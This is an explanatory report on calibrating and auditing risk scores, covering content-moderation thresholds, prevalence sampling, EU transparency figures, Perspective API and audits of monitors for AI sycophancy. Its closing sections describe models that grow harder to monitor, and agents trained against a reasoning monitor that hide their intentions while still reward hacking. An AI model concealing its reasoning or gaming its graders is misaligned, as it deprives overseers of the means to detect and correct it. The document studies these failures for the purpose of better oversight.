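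The daily allowance has to be assumed because, as Deng proves, old labels alone cannot determine it. The same records are consistent with all of today's automatically approved payments being genuine or all of them being fraudulent. So even if a model ranked payments well last month, there may not be enough evidence to let it approve them today. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that wants software to pass or block replies without human review.

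People who reword dangerous requests to get past classifiers behave like fraudsters, but most users who push a model to agree with them aren't trying to fool a monitor. A capitulation score is therefore more likely to go out of date because the company releases a new model than because users adapt to the monitor. A release changes all the traffic at once, but the company knows the date in advance and can label the new model's replies before then.

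Rewarding a model during training for low risk scores may also teach it to fail in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The scores would then improve while the failures continued, and the developer would have no equivalent of chargebacks to reveal them.

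## What content moderation learned about automated thresholds

Social media companies have had to find ways to estimate how many violations their classifiers miss and how many harmless posts they remove, because they have no equivalent of the chargeback to reveal a hateful post that nobody reports.

### Remove, review or leave alone

A platform can divide a classifier's scores into bands. Software removes the posts with the highest scores, human moderators check those in the middle, and the rest stay up, although the platform may show some of them to fewer people. In this invented example, a platform receives a million posts a day and its scores are calibrated:

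| Probability of a violation | Response | Posts | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | Remove automatically | 1,000 | 970 |
| 80–95% | Remove automatically | 1,000 | 870 |
| 30–80% | Send to a moderator | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Below 30% | Leave up, or show to fewer people | 996,000 | 1,000 |

The software removes 2,000 posts, 160 of them by mistake. Raising the removal threshold from 80% to 95% cuts the mistakes to 30, but the platform must decide how to handle the 1,000 posts the software no longer removes. If moderators review them, their workload grows by half, and users may see the 870 violations among those posts before moderators reach them. If the posts stay up, the share of all violations that the platform catches falls from 74% to 51%, even if the moderators never make a mistake.

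Real systems use different parts of this scheme. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for website comment sections, by default rejects any comment that scores above 0.8 for toxicity. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes sites that publish low-scoring comments without review, sort comments by score for their moderators, or warn people before they post. Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is highly confident that they are harmless. As in any cascade, harmful posts can skip review if the models mistake them for harmless ones with high confidence.

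### Counting what gets through

The number of posts a platform removes is a poor measure of how many violations its users see. Removals rise when people post more violations, but also when the classifier improves or the threshold falls. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), for example, attributes a rise in spam removals on Instagram to a change in detection technology, and a fall in removals for organised hate on Facebook to a bug.

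Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content. The basic method is to draw a random sample of views and have reviewers label what the user saw. A prevalence of 0.08% means eight in every 10,000 views were of violating content. YouTube publishes a similar figure for videos, the violative view rate. Sampling views gives more weight to posts that many people saw and can reveal violations that the classifier scored near zero.

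Violations are rare, so the sample has to be large. Estimating a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 270,000 randomly chosen views. The result also depends on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reports that the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose because the company had trained its reviewers to label violations more accurately.

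### Meta's demand for more confidence

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. It kept looking for illegal content and severe violations, but began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. In December 2024, it had removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that 10–20% of those removals may have been mistakes. The company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required several layers of review for some removals, and turned off systems with too many errors while it worked on them.

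Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction at more than 75%. But EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals also fell by as much as 50%. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many mistakes, so the fall in mistakes doesn't by itself show that the remaining removals were more accurate.

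Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for the first time, at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram by the middle of 2026. These figures look better than the 80–90% implied by the estimate for December 2024, but the two measurements may not cover the same kinds of removal.

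A precision of about 90% also leaves many mistakes. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in the third quarter of 2025. If the total was 200 billion, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in early 2025, with the clearest exception being violent and graphic content on Facebook. Many of the posts Meta stopped removing may therefore have been harmless or seen by few people. The table combines these reports with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025.

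| Quarter | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured rate tripled in 18 months. Meta names its looser enforcement as a cause only for the first rise. Its explanations may be right, but outsiders cannot check them because the company changed its thresholds, detection systems and labelling at the same time. It also changed some of its rules, and SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on the platforms because the changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech.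 A post that no longer breaks the rules doesn't count towards prevalence, even if users see it just as often.

A better classifier can reduce misses without a lower threshold. Meta says it used language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, and the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Overall precision on Facebook stayed around 90%.

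### Error figures under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template for reporting the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave content alone. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language.

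Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in this format from eight platforms, covering July to December 2025. The platforms reported the first three columns of figures below. The last column is calculated from those three, assuming they all describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
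|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For every 100 violations in its test, TikTok would have missed 6.2 and wrongly flagged 2.3 harmless items. If those 8.5 errors were 8.2% of all decisions, the test had only about 104 items for every 100 violations. TikTok therefore probably tested its systems on content it already had reason to suspect, so the 93.8% recall is weak evidence of how well they catch violations that nobody had noticed.

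YouTube's figures imply a test set much closer to ordinary traffic. If about 1% of the items broke the rules, a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall of 0.15% could mean that it removes very little without human review, or that it calculated recall in an unusual way. Because violations are rare, Facebook could miss almost half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds up to 100%.

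Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from the same set of items. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89.6%, higher than it reported, even if the only harmless items in the test were the ones wrongly flagged. The company may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

The word "accuracy" has also changed meaning between announcements. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were accurate, but in the common template 97.6% is TikTok's precision and its accuracy is 91.8%.

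The breakdown by language is incomplete too. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The template covers only decisions, so a platform can fill it in completely without showing whether its scores are calibrated.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, makes Perspective API, the classifier behind the Coral add-on. The API has offered free toxicity scores since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, a score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is. An insult that everyone finds mildly rude should therefore score higher than a coded threat that few readers recognise.

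Many people read the scores differently. An early article in MIT Technology Review described the sentence "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" as "79 percent toxic". In an interview on Community Signal's *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, Jigsaw's CJ Adams accepted the criticism that the public demonstration, where anyone could type a sentence and see its score, had given people the wrong idea. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, but the Coral add-on rejected comments automatically by default.

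The scores are not reliable as probabilities either. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton et al., 2020) measured the effect on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. Five people labelled 1,000 tweets sampled evenly across the range of scores. The scores ranked the tweets well (AUROC 0.899), but a tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being toxic.

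Recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06 on held-out tweets. The improvement on ordinary traffic could be larger or smaller, because tweets there are not spread evenly across the scores. The "true" probability of toxicity also depends heavily on whose labels are used, since one annotator marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and another marked 103.

Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how much gets flagged. One candidate received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7. Scores also changed when Jigsaw retrained the model, and users had no way to stay on the old version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. An operator who kept the same threshold would have flagged fewer of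 these prompts without choosing to.

Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that it will close after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another service. Those users will have to check what the new scores mean before reusing their old thresholds. For example, AWS's *Score definitions* explicitly says that its content filter scores show how strongly a text matches a harmful category, not how sure the model is, so a threshold of 0.8 would mean something different there than in Perspective.

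### One threshold, unequal errors

Perspective flags African American English disproportionately, according to research reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues. They cite Sap and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2021), who found the same pattern in academic classifiers. One likely cause is that a classifier learns to associate certain words with insults and then gives high scores to friendly conversation that uses them. If harmless posts in one dialect get higher scores, a single threshold will remove more of them than harmless posts in other dialects.

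Bias can also make scores too low. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so almost any threshold would catch the English word and miss the Hindi one.

Recalibrating the scores for each group helps only if the labels are fair. If annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, scores fitted to their labels will repeat the mistake. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bias came from them, from their instructions or from the texts. There may also be no single right label. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

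Even perfect calibration within each group doesn't make the error rates equal. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, and every post scores either 0.80 or 0.02. In both groups, 80% of the posts that score 0.80 break the rules, as do 2% of those that score 0.02. If 100 posts from the first group score 0.80 but only ten from the second do, removing all of these posts takes down 20 harmless posts from the first group and two from the second. The false-positive rate is 2.2% for the first group and 0.2% for the second. The platform could narrow the gap with a higher threshold for the first group, but it would then leave up posts that it would remove if they came from the second group.

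### Appeals as labels

When a user appeals a removal, a reviewer looks at the post again, and the decision can serve as a new label. But users who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from 1,000 users, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 40 appeal, as do 90 of the other 900, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The platform then restores 31% of the appealed posts and 4% of all removed posts, but the true error rate is 10%.

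Appeals can also hide unequal treatment. If speakers of one dialect appeal half as often as other users because they expect to lose, their wrongful removals will seem half as common. A classifier trained on the appeal results would then get fewer corrections for that dialect, even if it makes more mistakes there. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that users cannot appeal when there are extreme safety concerns, so appeals produce no labels for the most serious alleged violations.

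Random samples of removed posts avoid this bias. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers relabel such a sample, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. Neither method finds misses, because the samples include only removed posts and people don't appeal when their own posts stay up. The EU's template counts complaints from people whose reports led to no action, but these cover only misses that someone noticed.

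Combining Meta's precision and prevalence figures doesn't give its recall either, because precision counts posts and prevalence counts views.

### From public posts to private conversations

Meta could stop looking for some minor violations because other users could still report them. A private conversation with an AI model has no bystanders to report a problem, so if an operator raises the threshold for flagging capitulation, most of the additional cases it misses will stay hidden unless someone samples conversations at random.

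Each reply normally has one reader, so sampling turns is the same as sampling views, which makes random sampling simpler. But to recognise a capitulation, reviewers must also read the earlier turns. If that takes five minutes per case, labelling 270,000 turns would take 22,500 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. It would also expose many private conversations to reviewers.

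Operators will therefore want language models to do most of the labelling, as Meta has begun to do when measuring prevalence. Perspective's history shows the danger. Researchers used it to filter training data, label examples and then grade the resulting models, so models that shared its mistakes scored well. If the same model is used to raise alerts and measure the failure rate, any capitulation it cannot recognise will be missing from both.

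Appeals would be even less useful here than they are on social media, because the model does not appeal when a monitor blocks its reply. Users' complaints have the same bias as their ratings, which tend to favour a model that agrees with them. An operator who treated complaints as evidence of false alarms would train the monitor to allow replies in which the model gives in to users.

Unequal errors could carry over to conversation monitoring even though the monitor scores the model's behavior, not the user's. A monitor that reads the whole conversation might score a user's dialect or blunt style as pressure and interrupt that user more often. Jigsaw tested Perspective for a similar bias by putting different identity terms into the same template sentences. An operator could rewrite the user's messages in another dialect, keep the model's replies the same, and check whether the risk scores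 change.

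## Checking whether a deployed score still tells the truth

A calibration test reflects the users, the monitored model and the labels at the time of the test. All of these can change after launch, and an operator who acts on alerts also changes the outcomes the score predicts.

### Why calibration goes out of date

New users and topics can make a score's probabilities inaccurate without changing how well it ranks cases. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model* (2023) tested, on two new groups of people, a model that predicts cannabis use disorder. The predicted number of cases was 51% of the actual number in one group and 30% in the other. Adding a constant to the log-odds in each group brought the predicted totals within 1% of the actual ones, and the AUROCs stayed at 0.66 and 0.73. The close match is unsurprising, because the researchers estimated each constant from the same group's outcomes.

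The ranking can also fail in a new setting. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an outside test at one large hospital found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

A new version of the monitored model can have a similar effect. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models on the same set of conversations in which users pressure the model. In one, a parent insists that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. Newer models generally gave in less, so a monitor calibrated on an old model would tend to overstate the risk. But all nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in both times they were tested on a conversation in which a nursing student wants the model to be happy about a plan to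 drop out in the final semester and run an Etsy shop. Seven of the nine gave in on no other conversation. Lowering every score by the same amount would make the scores for conversations like this one too low.

The operator can also cause the change by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. In the FIGS tests, Pulipaka and colleagues cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% by telling it to put accuracy first. A forecast made at the start of a conversation from the old rate would then be almost nine times the new rate.

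Finally, the labels may change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. If a new judge counted turn 7 of the boiling-water conversation as a failure because the reply left out the correct answer, the observed failure rate would rise and the risk scores would look too low.

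An operator can separate some of these causes by keeping a fixed set of old transcripts and rerunning the monitor and the judge on them. Different scores mean the monitor has changed, and different labels mean the judge has. Sending a fixed set of user messages to the new model shows whether its behaviour has changed. If none of the three checks shows a change, the likely causes are new users, new topics or the operator's own interventions.

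### When an alert prevents the failure it predicted

Suppose 1,000 conversations reach a score of 0.60, and 600 of them would fail if the system did nothing. The system raises an alert in each one and adds an instruction that prevents two thirds of the failures. Only 200 conversations then fail. The 400 prevented failures count as false alarms, so the alerts seem to have a precision of 20%.

A reliability diagram made after launch would show these scores as three times too high, although they were correct predictions of what would happen without an intervention. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. Measured discrimination can also fall when a model's use is preventing failures, since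 the interventions prevent them mainly among the highest-scoring cases.

Recalibrating on the new outcomes makes the problem worse. The operator would lower the score from 0.60 to 0.20, below an alert threshold of 0.50. The system would stop intervening, 600 conversations would fail, and the next recalibration would raise the score to 0.60 again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated updating can produce this kind of oscillation, or can settle at a point where the scores predict the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

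An intervention can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. Doctors withhold a form of life support because the figure is below 10%, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct. Something similar could happen in a conversation if an unnecessary warning annoyed the user, who then pushed harder until the model complied.

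### Leaving some alerts unanswered

An operator can estimate what would have happened without an intervention by withholding it from a small random share of alerts. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk by Manapat, describes this method at the payment company Stripe. In its worked example, 100,000 of a million payments score high enough to block, but the system lets a random 5% of them through. Of those 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 of the 100,000, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 would have been fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score too low to block, so the system catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

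If alerts went unanswered in 5% of the 1,000 conversations above, about 30 of those 50 conversations would fail. The estimated risk would be 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%, which is enough to reject the misleading figure of 20%. With the usual response, only about ten of the 50 would have failed, so the test would allow about 20 extra failures.

If the share of alerts that go unanswered varies with the score, the operator weights each unanswered alert by 1 divided by its chance of going unanswered. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) derives this formula for calibration curves. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tried this kind of weighting in a simulation where the predictions were correct by design. The weighted failure rate was 41.8%, close to the predicted 41.3%.

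The alerts used to check the score have to be chosen at random. Reviewers tend to dismiss alerts that look harmless, so checking the score against only the dismissed alerts would make it look too high. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) found that a method that ignored some of the reasons behind past decisions underestimated risk, with very large errors for the people at highest risk.

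Leaving alerts unanswered exposes some users to harm in order to improve the system for others. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing how many patients to treat without guidance from the score, weighing the benefit of a better updated score against the harm to those patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) also considers autonomy and justice, which a calculation of average harm can overlook. An operator might reasonably leave 50 alerts about the boiling point of water unanswered, especially if users have agreed to take part in tests, but should never leave an alert unanswered when a user seems to be in danger of suicide.

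Two alternatives do less harm. The operator can skip interventions only for scores just above the threshold, where acting and not acting have almost the same expected loss, but this doesn't test the highest scores. Or it can continue a copy of the conversation offline with a simulated user and no intervention. This puts nobody at risk, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

### Designing an audit

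Random sampling is the simplest way to audit a score, but it requires many labels when failures are rare. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. At that rate, an operator would have to label about 284,000 random turns to find 100 failures (100 / 0.000352). If the monitor caught 74 of them, its estimated recall would be 74%, with an interval of 65% to 82%.

An operator who labels n independent turns and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that calculator hacking had become rarer than 35.2 per 100,000 would take about 8,500 turns without a case.

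Sampling by score needs far fewer labels:

1. Choose a period of traffic and a written definition of the failure, and divide the turns into bands by score.
2. Draw turns at random from every band, including the lowest, but take a much larger share of the high scores.
3. Shuffle the turns and hide the scores and alerts from the labellers, who might otherwise look harder for a failure in a turn scored 0.90.
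4. Weight each labelled turn by the number of turns it stands for.
5. Estimate the failure rate in each band, then the precision and recall, each with an interval.

In this invented example, an operator audits a million turns after releasing a new model. There are 352 failures, but the operator doesn't know that.

| Score | Turns | Average score | Turns labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
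|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 400 | 65% | 400 | 160 | 160 | 40% (35–45%) |
| 0.10–0.50 | 2,000 | 14% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 5.0% (3.8–6.5%) |
| 0.01–0.10 | 10,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 12 | 60 | 0.6% (0.3–1.0%) |
| Below 0.01 | 987,600 | 0.01% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0–0.1%) |

Plotting each band's failure rate against its average score gives a reliability curve. In the top three bands, the odds of failure are about a third of what the scores imply. A fall in the base rate would produce this pattern, and subtracting 1.1 from the scores' log-odds would correct most of the error.

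At an alert threshold of 0.10, there are 2,400 alerts, of which an estimated 260 are true. The estimated precision is 10.8%, with an interval of about 9.5% to 12.2%. The audit by bands needs 6,400 labels, whereas a random sample of 284,000 turns would have given a wider interval, 8.5% to 13.2%, because it would have included only about 680 alerts.

The labellers found 222 failures in 6,400 turns. Without the weights, that would give a failure rate of 3.5%, about 100 times the true rate. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also deliberately oversampled rare categories, and it kept its raters blind to the judge's verdicts. Because of the oversampling, it does not report the judge's overall accuracy on the sample.

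*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit on a real collection of interview notes in which most paragraphs were not about wages, the topic of interest. Compared with random sampling, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036.

Some auditors replace the bands with a formula. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) includes schemes that select cases in proportion to a power of the score. If the formula uses the square root, a turn scored 0.64 is 80 times as likely to be selected as one scored 0.0001. With either method, the operator should use the score only to choose which turns people label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*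 (2026) makes this an explicit rule.

### What low scores still hide

The audit's estimate of recall is much less reliable than its estimate of precision. The audit sample included no failures with scores below 0.01, so the estimated total was 320 failures and the estimated recall was 260 out of 320, or 81%. The lowest band actually contained 32 failures, so the true recall was 260 out of 352, or 74%. The sample of 3,000 turns had only a 9% chance of including any of those 32.

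If the sample from the lowest band had included one failure, that failure would have counted as 329, and the estimated recall would have fallen to 40%. By the 3/n rule, a sample with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1% in that band, or almost 1,000 failures, so the true recall could be as low as 20%. To show that the band held fewer than 100 failures, the operator would need about 29,600 labelled turns without a failure. But the band actually held 32, so a sample that large would more likely than not include at least one.

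Labelling mistakes do the most damage here too. If labellers wrongly marked one safe turn in 1,000 as a failure, the 3,000 low-scoring turns would produce about three false failures, which would count as nearly 1,000 after weighting. A second person should therefore confirm every failure found among the low scores.

A different kind of scorer can help with the search. If the monitor is a probe, for example, the operator could run a judge with access to the correct answers over the low-scoring turns, then label the ones the judge flags. The operator has to measure the judge's error rate on those same turns, because *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that judges are rarely equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Failures that both scorers miss will still turn up only in the random sample.

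### How far labellers agree

People agree fairly well on whether a model gave in when the correct answer is known. The three annotators in *Talked Out of the Truth* had a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87 on whether an answer was sycophantic, but pairs of them had a κ of only 0.35 to 0.46 on the kind of drift in the model's reasoning. Parikh found a similar gap. Language models matched the researcher's own labels of whether a model held its position with a κ of 0.84 to 0.91, but three people labelling how it held or gave in had an alpha of only 0.46.

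Agreement is lower for sycophancy in general. It was 0.60 when people rated severity on the four-point FIGS scale and 0.67 for the three annotators in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), who labelled just 48 conversations. For deception, *DECOR* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 between experts who labelled models' replies, but 0.55 for replies about education.

The evidence on whether reviewers agree about manipulation is mixed. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two people labelled 100 examples with a κ of 0.78, but they had a full packet of evidence about each case, which a reviewer of a live conversation would lack. Akbulut and colleagues found almost no agreement beyond chance among reviewers who labelled borderline examples of manipulative cues.

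Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a researcher and a judge agreed on sycophancy in 94.7% of cases, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 85% agreement, as it would if each labeled about 8% of the cases sycophantic. The problem is much worse with rarer failures. If two reviewers each flagged 35 turns in 100,000 and never chose the same one, they would still agree on 99.93% of turns.

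Disagreement between reviewers limits how precisely anyone can test a score. Suppose one reviewer marks 160 of the 400 highest-scoring turns as failures and another marks 120. The failure rate is 40% by one standard and 30% by the other, and labelling more turns won't show which is right. The operator should draw a separate reliability curve for each reviewer and not claim a margin of error smaller than the gap between the curves.

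A monitor can, however, agree with people's majority vote more often than they agree with one another. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time, while a judge agreed with their majority vote 81.5% of the time. A majority vote cancels out individual slips, but it doesn't determine what should count as a failure. When Parikh's models gave in to the nursing student, in 87% of the failures they only took back the warning and didn't endorse the plan. Many people would consider that a kind reply, and a rule that counted only endorsements would exclude it.

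### When the model becomes harder to monitor

A new model can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. In December 2025, OpenAI found that training at its then-current scale did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra when the monitor reads only the model's written reasoning.

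The comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, includes tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of the difference arose because Astra writes less reasoning and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw only actions and answers did better. Written reasoning may never have been a good way to detect capitulation, since monitorability was already very low in the 2025 study's test of reasoning about sycophancy.

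A model that becomes harder to monitor can appear to behave better. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's failures and 40% of its successor's. If both models fail equally often, the number of true alerts halves. OpenAI's count of flags for serious misbehaviour fell by about half from Sol to Astra. Astra also did better in separate alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but an operator cannot tell from the flag count alone how large it was. To check whether behaviour has changed, an operator can have people label random replies and actions from both models. This works best for failures that are visible in the transcript, such as capitulation on a factual question. Deception is harder to label because the missing reasoning may have been the best evidence of what the model believed.

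An apparent fall in monitorability can also be a statistical error. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which monitors seemed to get worse at detecting deliberate underperformance as training went on. The model had almost stopped underperforming, and most of the remaining cases were noise. The researchers had picked cases that seemed to show the behaviour and then measured the monitor on the same samples. They now use 60% of the samples to pick cases and the rest to measure the monitor. An operator who checks 50 topics and finds one that looks badly calibrated should likewise check new turns on that topic before changing its scores.

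### Training against the monitor

A developer with a good monitor will want to reward the model for low risk scores, but too much of this training can make the scores misleading. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers tried it with a monitor that read AI agents' reasoning and looked for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its work is graded. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions in their reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

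The same training can therefore both reduce failures and make the score less reliable. Suppose a model fails in 1,000 of every million turns, and the monitor catches 800 of those failures. After training against the monitor, the model fails in 500, and the monitor catches 100. An operator who assumed that recall was still 80% would estimate from those 100 catches that the model had failed 125 times, a quarter of the true number.

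Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their FIGS judge as a reward or a data filter, because a model trained that way would learn to satisfy the ten rules as the judge applies them, which is not quite the same as avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning and is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind to Astra. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor anyway, so avoiding such training is not enough to keep a monitor reliable.

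A developer that trains a model against a monitor needs a second monitor, preferably of a different kind, and a set of human labels, both kept out of training. If the first monitor's alerts fall much faster than the failures found in a random audit, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the monitor. Repeatedly choosing the training run or system prompt with the lowest scores also selects for behavior that avoids alerts, though less strongly, even if the score is never used as a reward.
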